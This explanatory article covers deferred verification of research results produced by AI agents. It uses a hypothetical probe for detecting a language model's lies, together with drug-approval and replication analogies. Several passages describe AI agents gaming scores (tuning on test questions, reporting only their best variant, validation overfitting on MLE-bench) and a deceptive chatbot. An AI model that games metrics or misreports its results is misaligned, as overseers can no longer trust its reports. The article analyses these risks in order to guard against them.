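# Deferred verification of AI research milestones through later use of the results

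## Accepting research results before they are checked

Deferred verification is a way to handle research results that arrive faster than people can check them. A research group provisionally accepts a reported result, lets other projects build on it, and relies on later events to show whether it was right. The method matters more now that AI agents (language models that use tools and work through long tasks with little supervision) can produce research results in bulk.

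In a hypothetical case, an AI developer wants to know when its language model is lying, and assigns a team of AI agents to build a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally while it produces an answer). The target is to catch nine in ten deceptive answers on a set of test questions, with few false alarms. After a weekend, the agents report success and hand over a score, a long write-up, several thousand lines of code and the logs of two hundred experiments. Three other projects could use the probe immediately. The first would remove deceptive answers from training data, the second would compare two training methods by how often the resulting models lie, and the third would monitor a chatbot that is already in use.

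The developer can have two researchers check the code and logs for two weeks while the three projects wait, or it can let the projects start on Monday with the unchecked probe and see how well they go.

A *milestone* is a stated research result that a program set out to reach, such as this probe with its target score. In *immediate review*, people examine the work behind a milestone before anyone builds on it. *Provisional acceptance* means marking a milestone as unverified but letting later work rely on it. Without the mark, the probe would soon pass for an established tool and nobody would think to look back at it. *Deferred verification* then uses what happens afterwards to settle whether the milestone holds.

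*Downstream use* of the probe is any later work that takes it as an input. The probe's *dependents* are all the later results that rely on it, directly or through other results. Suppose the second project finds fewer lies under training method B, so a fourth team trains the company's next model with method B. That model is a dependent of the probe, even if that team has never heard of the probe.

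If the probe is faulty, the *detection delay* is the time between its acceptance and the discovery of the fault. This delay can be long even when experts use a result constantly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) mentions the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a theorem in quantum information that appeared in 2010. Many researchers relied on it, but thirteen years passed before anyone found a gap in its proof. The lemma was later proved another way, so the gap did not invalidate the work that relied on it.

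### Why checking has fallen behind

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, attributes the problem to a change in the effort needed to produce a paper relative to the effort needed to check one. A plausible paper used to take expertise, data and months of work, which kept many unreliable papers from being written. AI has made plausible papers easy to produce, while the work of checking one has fallen much less. To find out whether a claim is valid, a reader has to trace it back through the evidence, the methods and assumptions that the paper may not state, and every other reader who wants to be sure has to repeat that work. A field can keep its literature reliable only while its members have enough time to check all the papers.

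Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into that limit. They gave groups of commercially available agents a topic or a whole field, supplied no scientific ideas, and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had material for 45 papers and 8 programs of laboratory experiments. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. If one person spent three working days on each of the 53 items, which is short for a careful reading of a paper, a full review would take about 160 working days, or more than seven months. The two found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, which is encouraging but leaves open how much of the rest is sound.

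Research on AI itself is in the same position. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, describes automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and analyse experiments on making AI systems behave as intended. It reports that these agents produce "far more methods than a human could inspect by rerunning them". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects similar remarks from inside AI companies. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if its staff cannot review code as quickly as its model Claude writes it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, says he barely looks at raw code any more.

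Submissions to academic venues give a rough measure of the pressure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. Its committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 and limited each author to five, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. STOC's public list in November 2026 still had 1,665 papers, about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year. Some journals can no longer review every paper they receive. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, reproduces a letter in which a journal rejects a paper without review because its reviewing capacity "has not been able to keep pace".

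AI systems already do much of the checking in mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so people need only check that the formal statement means what the authors intended. No such program can certify a deception probe. Agents can still review the probe's code and write-up, but reviewers built on similar models tend to miss the same errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine model judges can be equivalent to only about two independent votes.

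There is also some direct evidence from a randomized study by Brodeur and co-authors, in which 103 teams assessed whether published research could be reproduced. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that teams of people alone scored 94 percent, people with AI assistance 91 percent, and teams led by AI about 37 percent. These results reflect the systems those teams used, and newer ones may do much better. But Ma doubts that better models will be enough, because one improvement in generation yields many more papers at once, while someone has to apply an improvement in verification to each paper in turn.

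Ma's argument is strongest for open publishing, where anyone can submit anything. A company that runs its own agents could slow them down to the speed of its reviewers, but it would then give up much of the speed it uses agents for, so accepting results first and checking them later looks attractive.

### Steering by milestones

Deferral appeals most to people who direct research by setting goals. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption at which hundreds or thousands of agents run and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying that Anthropic is one step short of that stage and working toward it. Milestones suit this way of working because a research director can name a result and a target, let the agents decide how to reach it, and look again when they report that they have.

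The first difficulty is finding out whether the agents have really reached the milestone. The probe's score might be high because the agents tuned it on the test questions. They might have tried two hundred variants and reported only the highest-scoring one. Or perhaps every deceptive answer in the test came from a prompt that told the model to play a liar, so the probe detects the instruction and would miss a lie the model told unprompted. To rule these out, somebody has to check the code, data and logs immediately, which is the work the director hoped to avoid by using milestones to direct the research.

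People who run such agents describe the same thing. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an account of long autonomous runs in mathematics, reports that working out which approaches advanced and which failed "requires substantial review", and that some apparent progress does not hold up when checked. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide, describes a shift in the human role to setting direction and reviewing periodically, but says the agent's final report still needs careful, rigorous review.

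In Gusev and Bernal Neira's runs, agents wrote software that computes lower bounds for optimization problems and attaches to each bound a certificate that a separate program can check. The agents reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems, and a director who looked only at this milestone would have seen 269 successes, each with a passing check. Another agent then audited the checking program and found that it had been accepting steps it should have rejected. After repairs, only 188 of the old records passed, and a fresh run certified 203. The audit did not show any of the bounds to be false, but it showed that many of the certificates did not prove them.

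He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, give a more general reason for caution. They argue that an agent that repeatedly raises a score adapts to whatever the score rewards, including its flaws, so the score that guides a search cannot also certify what the search finds. They cite an analysis of MLE-bench, a benchmark that awards medals for machine-learning work, in which agents submitted the solutions that did best on their own validation data. The agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had submitted the solutions that did best on the hidden test. Some of that gap must be luck, because choosing solutions by their test scores favors those that happened to do well on that test.

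He and his colleagues would judge the results by evidence the agents could not adapt to, such as an independent replication or a *held-out test*, which uses data or tasks kept hidden during development. A held-out test would expose a probe that the agents had tuned on the visible questions. It would not expose the problem with the role-played liars if the hidden questions came from the same source as the visible ones.

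Bodkin and colleagues reach a conclusion that conflicts with deferral. They argue that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless", and they propose audits in which the responsible people must explain a sampled piece of work, unaided, or stop development on it until they can. A defender of provisional acceptance can answer that it is not approval, because the milestone is marked as unchecked by any person. This answer holds only if the people who use the result know about the mark. If the fourth team in the example hears that method B produces fewer lies, but not that the evidence came from an unverified probe, provisional acceptance has become ordinary acceptance without anyone deciding that it should.

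Some research programs mark unchecked results as provisional. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a two-year roadmap for AI-run science, lists 18 numbered milestones and labels their statuses "provisional and subject to confirmation" against the evidence it cites.

### James on credit

People relied on unchecked results long before AI. In *Pragmatism*, a set of lectures from 1907, the philosopher William James argued that people hold most of their beliefs without checking them. He gave the example of a clock on the wall of the lecture hall. Nobody there has seen its works, yet everyone takes it for a clock and uses it to time the lecture, and they count the belief as true as long as nothing goes wrong. "Truth lives, in fact, for the most part on a credit system", he wrote, comparing beliefs to banknotes, which pass from person to person so long as nobody refuses them.

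James said that credit of this sort needs "direct face-to-face verifications somewhere", a condition less well known than the image itself. Without such verifications, the whole structure collapses like a financial system with no cash behind it. People may rely on each other's checks, but "beliefs verified concretely by SOMEBODY are the posts of the whole superstructure."

James was defending a contested theory of truth, on which an idea becomes true by being verified. His remark about credit does not depend on that theory. Someone who thinks the clock is a clock whether or not anyone opens it can still agree that most people never open it and that somebody should.

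In the example, the condition means that a person must at some point compare the probe's flags with answers already known to be lies. Otherwise, the three projects might cite one another's results for a year, and the results might all agree, even though they depend on a probe that nobody has tested on known lies.

James gave two reasons why it is usually reasonable to skip the check. The first is that skipping it saves time, which is also the reason for deferring checks in AI research. The second is that things come in kinds, so a person who has verified one example can leave the others of its kind unchecked. Research managers should be more cautious about relying on the second reason. People understand well how clocks resemble one another, but whether a probe that works on one language model is the same kind of thing as a probe for its successor is an open research question.

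### Use, prediction and the trade-off

Later events can confirm or refute a provisionally accepted milestone through use or through prediction. Confirmation through use comes from work that relies on the milestone. The first project removes every answer that the probe flags, trains a model on the rest, and measures that model's honesty without using the probe. If the model turns out more honest, this is some evidence that the probe works. If it does not, something in the chain is wrong, and the probe is one of several possible causes.

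To confirm a milestone through prediction, someone must write down what it implies about a case that has not yet come up. For example, another team might be about to train a model to lie about one subject and tell the truth about everything else. Before that model exists, the developer records a prediction that the probe will flag the model's answers on that subject and no others. Running the probe on the trained model then tests the prediction.

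Verifying a result through downstream use takes little extra effort, because the projects would do most of the work anyway. Someone has to think through a prediction beforehand and check the outcome later.

Whichever route a developer relies on, deferring review saves time now, but errors may compound before anyone notices them. For the probe, it saves two researchers a fortnight of work and three projects a fortnight of waiting, and the saving recurs with every milestone the agents report. If the probe is wrong, though, the harm grows until someone detects the error. The first project throws out good data and keeps bad, the second may recommend the worse training method, and the third reassures people about a chatbot that is lying to them. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, warns that without rigorous verification small errors can compound into years of wasted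 effort. Bodkin and colleagues note that removing a flaw from a trained model requires retraining, and that the flaw may not be detectable at all.

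## How provisional acceptance works, step by step

To accept the probe provisionally, the developer fills in a record before anyone uses it. Suppose the agents tested the probe on 500 deceptive and 500 honest answers. On the Monday when the three projects start, the record could look like this:

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the company's current model, the probe flags at least 90 percent of deceptive answers and at most 5 percent of honest ones. |
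| Evidence | The probe flagged 460 of 500 deceptive answers and 10 of 500 honest ones. Nobody has checked the code, the logs or the origin of the deceptive answers. |
| Status | Unverified |
| Users | Training-data filter, comparison of training methods, chatbot monitor |
| Deciding event | Another team finishes a version of the model that lies about one subject only. The probe passes if it meets the claimed rates on that model and fails if it misses more than half of the lies. Reviewers decide anything in between. |
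| Deadline | Six weeks from Monday |
| Restore point | Copies of the training data, models, code and accepted results as they stood before Monday |

The claim has to be narrow enough for a later event to contradict it. "The probe detects lies" is too broad, because it covers every model and every kind of lie, and its defenders could explain away almost any failure. The evidence entry also lists the checks nobody has done, because teams using the probe may never read the write-up.

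Every result that relies on the probe needs the same "unverified" mark. When the second project reports fewer lies under method B, its report should name the probe and give the probe's status. The fourth team, which trains the company's next model with method B, then knows to add itself to the list of users. Otherwise the list would omit the fourth project, which would be the most expensive to redo.

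The developer chooses the deciding event in advance, along with which results count as a pass or a fail, but the result could still be unclear. If the probe caught 70 percent of the lying model's lies, the shortfall might come from the probe or from the extra training, which may have changed the activations that the probe reads. People with six weeks of work built on the probe would be tempted to call this result a pass, so reviewers make the decision, as specified in the record.

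A *restore point* is a saved state of the research program that the developer can return to. The developer has to save it before the first project removes any training data. If the probe fails, the developer can then do a *rollback*, which means withdrawing the milestone and redoing or discarding its dependents.

If the probe passes, the developer changes its status to "confirmed", but only for the stated claim. If it fails, the status becomes "withdrawn" and the rollback begins once someone has established that the probe, rather than another part of the test, was at fault. If the deadline arrives without a result, perhaps because the other team cancelled its model, the acceptance lapses. A lapse doesn't count against the probe, but no new project may rely on the probe and existing projects stop extending their work until the two researchers carry out the review that the developer put off.

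### Keeping the record as a graph

A table is enough for one milestone, but a program with hundreds of them also has to record how they connect. Ma proposes a format that could do this, called a *blueprint*. It is a graph whose nodes include claims, pieces of evidence and assumptions, joined by links such as "supports" and "contradicts". Each node has a status. A claim moves from draft to stated to supported, and evidence moves from missing to cited to verified (checked independently). An assumption is either given or questioned. The software warns the author when a claim marked "supported" has no support, or when claims support one another in a circle.

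In a blueprint of the probe, the claim would be "stated" and the test score would be "cited". The most useful node might be an assumption that the write-up leaves out, that the model's activations look alike whether it lies on instruction or unprompted. A reviewer who doubts this can attach an objection, which Ma calls a risk, to the claim. That takes much less time than reading several thousand lines of code.

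Ma adapted the idea from leanblueprint, a tool for planning formal proofs, in which Lean determines whether a statement counts as proved. In Ma's blueprints, a status is only the author's current position, and others can contest it. Agents that write blueprints could mark their own claims as supported, so a developer that uses blueprints for provisional acceptance should not let the agents that produced a result change its status. The developer would also have to add the deciding event, the deadline and the "lapsed" status, because Ma's standard vocabulary doesn't include them. The format does let users define their own statuses.

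Ma has built a prototype but has not yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers time. An agent can produce a blueprint that is plausible but false, just as it can with a paper. Ma argues, more modestly, that a reviewer can challenge each link separately, which makes some inconsistencies easier to find.

### Sherlock

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest working system, software from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin that runs agent workflows. It handles tasks that take minutes, whereas research programs take months. A workflow splits a task into steps and passes the output of each step to the steps that need it. Each step is a call to a language model, sometimes with a tool such as web search.

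Checking each step is slow and expensive because the verifier itself makes model calls. It may ask a model to criticize and revise its answer, take a majority vote among several answers, or have two models debate. Ro and colleagues measured verifiers that multiplied a step's running time by up to 28.9 and its cost by up to 53.2. Yet on instruction-following, coding and mathematics tasks, most verifiers left well over half of the outputs unchanged. A workflow that waits for every check therefore spends much of its time on checks that don't change the output.

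Sherlock lets the later steps start immediately. When a step finishes, its status becomes "verifying", and the steps that need its output start using it while the verifier runs in the background. If the verifier confirms the output, the later work stands. If the verifier changes the output, Sherlock compares the two versions and keeps the later work if they mean the same thing. Otherwise, it discards everything that relied on the old version and reruns those steps with the corrected one.

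The comparison has to be quick, so Sherlock measures how much wording the two versions share. This works reasonably well for instructions and tool use. For code and mathematics, where one changed character can make an answer wrong, the measures Ro and colleagues tried did no better than chance. Sherlock therefore redoes the later steps whenever the verifier revises a code or mathematics output.

Sherlock also limits how far the later steps can get. It starts only as many as it can finish before the verifier is done, and users can set a budget for the expected waste:

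expected waste = (1 − *m*) × *C*

Here *m* is the probability that the verifier agrees with the output, and *C* is the cost of running and checking the steps that started early. If the verifier agrees four times in five and the early steps cost $10, the expected waste is $2. An error that the verifier can detect lasts only until the verifier finishes running. A research program has no such natural limit, which is one reason the acceptance record includes a deadline.

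Ro and colleagues damaged workflow steps on purpose to decide which ones needed a verifier. They ran a workflow normally and noted the final result, then introduced a fault into one step, reran everything after it, and measured how much the final accuracy fell. The faults changed the step's instructions, removed part of its input, or replaced its output with a wrong one, in proportions based on an earlier study of how often each kind of failure occurs in practice. Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs, faults in the final step lowered accuracy the most, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step came next, since misreading the task at the start can affect everything afterwards. Later steps often repaired faults in the middle, although middle steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable than the others.

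The number of steps that used a faulty output made little difference to the damage the experiment measured. That finding may not apply to research, because the experiment measured damage to a single final answer. The probe feeds three projects whose results all matter, so a fault in it can harm all three.

On three benchmarks, Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3 percent over the same workflows with no verification, by adding checks and putting them in the right places. Running ahead of the checks instead of waiting for each one cut the average time to a fully verified result by 22 percent on instruction-following tasks, 31 percent on mathematics and 48.7 percent on coding. Ro and colleagues ran the steps on a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a stronger model would make different errors.

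Sherlock is good evidence that software can accept an output provisionally, track what relies on it and roll back when a check fails. It provides no evidence that use can replace the check, because it runs every verifier deliberately and keeps or rolls back an earlier output regardless of whether the later steps succeed.

### When a project may start on an unverified result

Sherlock can discard later work because that work consists of text and computation. Deleting it would not undo a step that had sent an email or charged a credit card. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) gives a rule for such cases. Fareed's method is riskier than Sherlock's because it starts a later step before the earlier one has produced anything, using a guess at the output.

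Under the rule, a step may run on an unverified input if it has no effects outside the system, such as drafting text or looking up a record. It may also run if rerunning it with a corrected input would overwrite the first run's effects, or if the system can hold the effects back until the check is complete, for example by delaying a message. Any other step has to wait for the check, no matter how much time an early start would save. Fareed makes the rule absolute because the method's calculation of losses includes only wasted computation, so it would leave out the harm from a wrongly sent email.

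The comparison of training methods satisfies this rule because it only trains and tests models inside the company. The training-data filter satisfies it if the project sets flagged answers aside instead of deleting them. The chatbot monitor does not, because a rollback cannot undo lies the chatbot told users while the staff trusted the probe. The developer could still run the probe alongside the existing monitor and log its flags without relying on them. The fourth team may train the next model but should not release it.

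Research also has effects that are harder to contain. If people in the company believe for six weeks that method B is better, they may change their plans without recording it, and withdrawing the probe will not reverse those decisions.

A developer can use the same distinction to decide where to spend its limited review time. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a small model look things up freely but stop it before the first action that would change something, such as a refund. A much larger model then reads the proposed steps, accepts those before the first mistake and corrects the mistaken step. Wang and colleagues argue that checking earlier would use the larger model's time on steps that can still be undone, and that checking later would be too late to prevent damage.

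On customer-service tasks, the pair came within one percentage point of the larger model's success rate and took about half as long. On long office workflows, it closed only 44 percent of the gap between the small model and the large one, so checking at the last reversible moment can still produce work well below the larger model's quality. For the developer in the example, the last reversible moments come just before the new monitor replaces the old one and just before the company releases the new model.

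### Accelerated drug approval

The United States has approved some medicines provisionally since 1992. Under accelerated approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a *surrogate measure*. This is an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit exists. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, trace the system to the HIV/AIDS crisis, when the usual trial requirements delayed patients' access to new treatments. They cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022.

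The probe's test score is also a surrogate measure, since the developer wants to catch real lies but has only a score on test questions. The FDA now requires the prescribing information to describe the uncertainty about a drug's benefit, much like the "unverified" mark. As with Sherlock, though, confirmation comes from a deliberate test, and years of prescriptions do not earn a drug full approval.

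*Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (Ronnebaum, 2026) reviewed 291 such approvals from 1992 to 2025. Companies had confirmed the benefit in 60 percent of cases, while 14 percent had ended in withdrawal and 26 percent were still unresolved. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 accelerated approvals for cancer from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 61 percent had become regular approvals, 19 percent had ended in withdrawal and 20 percent were unresolved.

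In both studies, roughly one in five of the approvals that reached an outcome failed, even though FDA experts had examined the evidence before each one. The rate for research milestones could be quite different, particularly if nobody examines them before accepting them. Confirmation is not always conclusive for drugs. Tibau and colleagues note that some confirmatory trials again use surrogate measures, which is like the developer confirming the probe with a second set of test questions from the same source.

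A recent drug withdrawal shows why the exact claim matters. On September 30, 2026, the FDA withdrew its accelerated approval of Zepzelca for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy, because a later trial failed to show longer survival. The drug's separate approval as a maintenance treatment remains in place (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, so it could withdraw approval for one use and leave the other in place. A developer with an equally precise record could withdraw the claim that the probe works on unprompted lies and keep the claim that it works on instructed ones.

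In the cancer study, drugs took a median of 3.1 years to reach regular approval and 3.8 years to be withdrawn. Confirmation seems to have become faster. Ronnebaum's median time to confirmation fell from 46 months for drugs approved up to 2014 to 34 months for later ones, and Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, report a fall from 4.3 to 2.3 years for cancer drugs. Ronnebaum's figures may overstate the fall, because they don't yet include recent drugs that will take six years to confirm.

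Many companies also miss their deadlines. Of 177 follow-up trials for approvals granted between 2012 and mid-2021, 54 percent missed their due date, according to a study reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The drug usually stays on sale in the meantime. The same thing happens with safety studies the FDA orders after an ordinary approval. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes the drug Tavneos, which the FDA approved in 2021 on condition that its maker run a further safety study. By the fall of 2025, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug was possibly or probably linked to liver damage, one of the side effects the study was meant to examine.

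Negative trial results do not always lead to quick action. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes four cancer uses whose approvals were eventually withdrawn. The first negative trial results became public 12 to 113 months after approval, and withdrawal took another 1 to 47 months. An acceptance record therefore needs a deadline for acting on a failure as well as a deadline for obtaining a result.

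It also helps to start the test before accepting the result. Among cancer approvals that were later withdrawn, Tibau and colleagues found a median of 3.8 years to withdrawal when the confirmatory trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years when it was not. For approvals that succeeded, Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* gives averages of 3 and 4.9 years to full approval. The early start may not have caused these differences, because companies with better drugs or more money may also start their trials sooner. The withdrawal figures also cover only 31 cases.

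Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* points out that recruiting patients for a trial can become difficult once they can get the drug without joining. A research program can lose its comparison group in a similar way. If every team filters its training data with the probe, no model trained on unfiltered data will be left for comparison, so the developer should set one aside before the projects begin.

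Congress changed the rules in 2022. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way when it grants approval, companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA can withdraw approvals faster. RAPS adds that the FDA may set enrollment targets and a completion date, and may rapidly withdraw approval if a company doesn't pursue the trial diligently. But approval still remains in force until the FDA or the company acts. A research program can reverse that default by having the probe's acceptance lapse after six weeks without a result, unless someone makes a case for extending it.

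## What successful later use shows about an earlier result

The acceptance record specifies one event that will decide whether the probe passes, but the three projects will produce results before then. Suppose the first project's results show after three weeks that a model trained on the filtered data is more honest. The less likely this success would have been with a faulty probe, the more it should raise the developer's confidence in the probe.

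*Diagnostic power* is how much a later success or failure should change confidence in the earlier result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the size of the change. It is simplest with odds, where a confidence of 80 percent becomes 4 to 1:

new odds = old odds × P(later success if the claim is true) / P(later success if it is false)

Suppose the developer is initially 80 percent confident that the probe works, and the project would succeed 90 percent of the time with a working probe and 60 percent of the time with a faulty one. The project could succeed even with a faulty probe because it might also have removed duplicates and badly written answers, and that alone could make the model more honest. Success multiplies the odds that the probe works by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. This raises them from 4:1 to 6:1, or about 86 percent confidence.

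The project could learn much more by training a second model for comparison, on the same data but with the same number of answers removed at random instead of by the probe. The project then counts as a success only if the first model is clearly more honest than the second. If the project would now succeed only 10 percent of the time with a faulty probe, success multiplies the odds that the probe works by 9, to 36 to 1, or about 97 percent.

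If the later work fails, the developer uses the chances of failure instead. In the first version, these are 10 percent with a working probe and 40 percent with a faulty one, so the odds that the probe works fall to a quarter of what they were.

| Success with a working probe | Success with a faulty probe | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 86% | 50% |
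| 90% | 10% | 97% | 31% |

Success in the weaker project raises confidence in the probe by only six points, but failure lowers it by thirty, so the developer should hear about failures even from projects that make poor tests. After a failure in the stronger project, there is still nearly a one-in-three chance that the probe works, so the record specifies that someone should establish the cause before a rollback.

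Several successes that are each weak evidence can together be strong evidence. If all three projects had the chances in the first row and all three succeeded, confidence would reach 93 percent. It would take six such successes to raise confidence more than one success from the stronger version. This assumes that the projects don't all share the same source of error. If they all measured honesty with the same flawed questions, the second and third successes would add very little confidence.

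Nobody knows the true percentages for a new probe, but the developer can ask each project's staff, before the project starts, what results they would expect if the probe were no better than chance. If they would expect much the same results as with a working probe, their success will be weak evidence that the probe works.

### When use is a real test

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on the probability of exposing an error. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025) says a claim has passed a severe test if the test would probably have found the claim false or flawed if, and only if, it is. The two versions of the filter project would expose a faulty probe 40 percent and 90 percent of the time. Mayo does not use such figures to calculate how probable a claim is, and *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) treats being well tested and being highly probable as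 different goals. Her approach is useful here because two people who disagree about the initial 80 percent can still agree that the weaker project would miss a faulty probe 60 percent of the time.

Later use is a real test of a claim only if the later work depends on the claim being true, the work would visibly fail if the claim were false, and the people doing it could not work around the failure.

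The fourth team's work does not depend on the claim being true. The model the team trains with method B could be capable and popular even if the probe were useless and method B produced models no more honest than method A does.

The chatbot monitor does need a working probe, but a failing probe would be hard to notice. A missed lie raises no alarm, so a month without flags could mean either that the chatbot was honest or that the probe missed every lie.

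If the first model trained in the filter project is no more honest than the comparison model, the staff can change the probe's threshold or retrain with different settings until a run looks better. Mayo warns that such searching often leads people to report effects that do not exist. If a faulty probe has a 10 percent chance of apparent success on each attempt, it has a 41 percent chance of at least one apparent success in five independent attempts. A report of success should then raise confidence from 80 percent to about 91 percent, instead of the 97 percent for a single attempt, but only a developer who knows about the other four attempts can make this correction.

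Laboratory biologists often build a test of earlier work into new experiments. Guttinger (2019), in *A New Account of Replication in the Experimental Life Sciences*, calls these tests *micro-replications*. His case study is a method for testing whether two proteins bind. The researcher attaches a tag to one protein, mixes it with the other in a test tube, pulls the tagged protein out with beads, and checks what came out with it. A careful researcher also runs controls, such as a pair of proteins that earlier work found to bind. If that pair fails to bind, the researcher cannot interpret the new result and has to ask whether the equipment or the earlier finding is at fault. Guttinger argues that such controls repeat earlier findings all the time, although surveys that count only dedicated replication studies don't include them.

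The staff could also add a control to the chatbot monitor. Each week they could mix in some answers they know to be lies, taken from conversations like the chatbot's own, and count how many the probe flags. This would show how often the probe misses lies and would take little extra work.

### How scientists test results by using them

Scientists already rely heavily on later use of results to correct errors. In *Self-correction in science*, the sociologists Peterson and Panofsky (2021) asked some scientists how well this works. They contacted all 189 members of the board of reviewing editors at the journal *Science*, who are active researchers in many fields, and interviewed 60 of them.

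Peterson and Panofsky distinguish two reasons for repeating someone else's work. In a *diagnostic replication*, researchers want to know whether the original claim is true, so they copy the method closely and try to stay neutral about the outcome. In an *integrative replication*, they want to use the result in their own work, so they copy only the parts they need, substitute available materials, and adjust the procedure until it works. The editors reported that integrative replication is common and purely diagnostic replication is rare. One biochemist said, "We'd never replicate it for the purpose of replicating it."

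How much an integrative replication can show depends on what Peterson and Panofsky call *task uncertainty*, which is low when researchers know the relevant variables and have standard procedures. An economist described colleagues who routinely rerun one another's calculations on public data and do not bother to write when the numbers match. A condensed matter physicist expected another group to reproduce any interesting result within six months, and said people discard results they cannot reproduce. Failures are much harder to interpret when task uncertainty is high. A neuropathologist said an experiment on a complex system can give completely different results in two competent laboratories, because nobody knows all the factors that affect it.

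In such a field, a failure to build on a finding can be weak evidence against it. An endocrinologist reported that about half of the findings his laboratory tried to build on did not work well enough to pursue. He guessed that with full effort the laboratory would fail to reproduce only 10 or 20 percent of all the findings it tried. If he was right, 60 to 80 percent of the findings it dropped could have been reproduced.

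Task uncertainty is low when someone reruns the agents' code for the probe on the same model and questions. They should get almost the same score, much like the economists with their shared data. Applying the probe to a new model is more like the endocrinologist's work, where task uncertainty is high, because nobody knows everything that shapes a model's activations.

Several editors argued that correction through use is a better way to spend a laboratory's time than exact replication. A parasitologist described a paper that he thought made no biological sense. His team spent two years repeating the study exactly and publishing their failure to get the same result, but the journal neither retracted nor corrected the original. Next time, he said, he would carry on with his own experiments and let the wrong result fade. Peterson and Panofsky call this *organic self-correction*: researchers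 build on what works and stop citing what does not. This process can also catch fraud when enough people need a result. A physicist said that Jan Hendrik Schön, who fabricated data in the early 2000s, could not escape when the whole world was trying to reproduce his work.

Researchers who can't build on a result often drop it without leaving a record. They may tell only their friends, so the next laboratory repeats the failure. One medical researcher recalled that as a young scientist he kept losing races to a rival who seemed to have "golden hands". He concluded that he was incompetent, but the rival was falsifying data.

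In *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?*, Pashler and Harris (2012) reject the idea that errors in a field will eventually be corrected given enough time, because they see no plausible way for this to happen. They also argue that loose replications are dangerous when journals prefer positive results, because researchers publish the variations that work and forget the ones that do not, until the literature seems to confirm an effect that does not exist.

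The interviews don't show how often organic correction succeeds. Peterson and Panofsky recorded what scientists said about their work, and the editors were older, more eminent and better funded than most. The accounts do suggest an easy improvement for a company that uses AI agents. The agents' logs already contain the failed attempts that human researchers would forget, so the company can require every project that stops using the probe to say so in the probe's record and explain why.

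### The Adam optimizer

Later use can also confirm that a tool works even when its published justification is wrong. This happened with Adam, the most popular *optimizer* for neural networks, an algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters during training to reduce its errors. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014, along with a proof that on a certain class of problems its average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice of parameters. Researchers had already adopted Adam widely when *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, by Reddi, Kale and Kumar, showed in 2018 that the proof was wrong and the theorem was false.

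At each step *t*, Adam takes the gradient *g*, which gives the slope of the error for each parameter, and updates two running averages:

*m*ₜ = β₁*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)*g*ₜ

*v*ₜ = β₂*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)*g*ₜ²

Adam then moves each parameter against the slope by an amount proportional to *m*ₜ/√*v*ₜ. The settings β₁ and β₂, both between 0 and 1, control how slowly old gradients lose their influence. Dividing by √*v*ₜ makes the steps smaller where recent gradients have been large. Kingma and Ba wrongly assumed in their proof that this scaling could never increase the effective learning rate over time. The rate can increase because *v*ₜ shrinks again once a large gradient has faded from the average.

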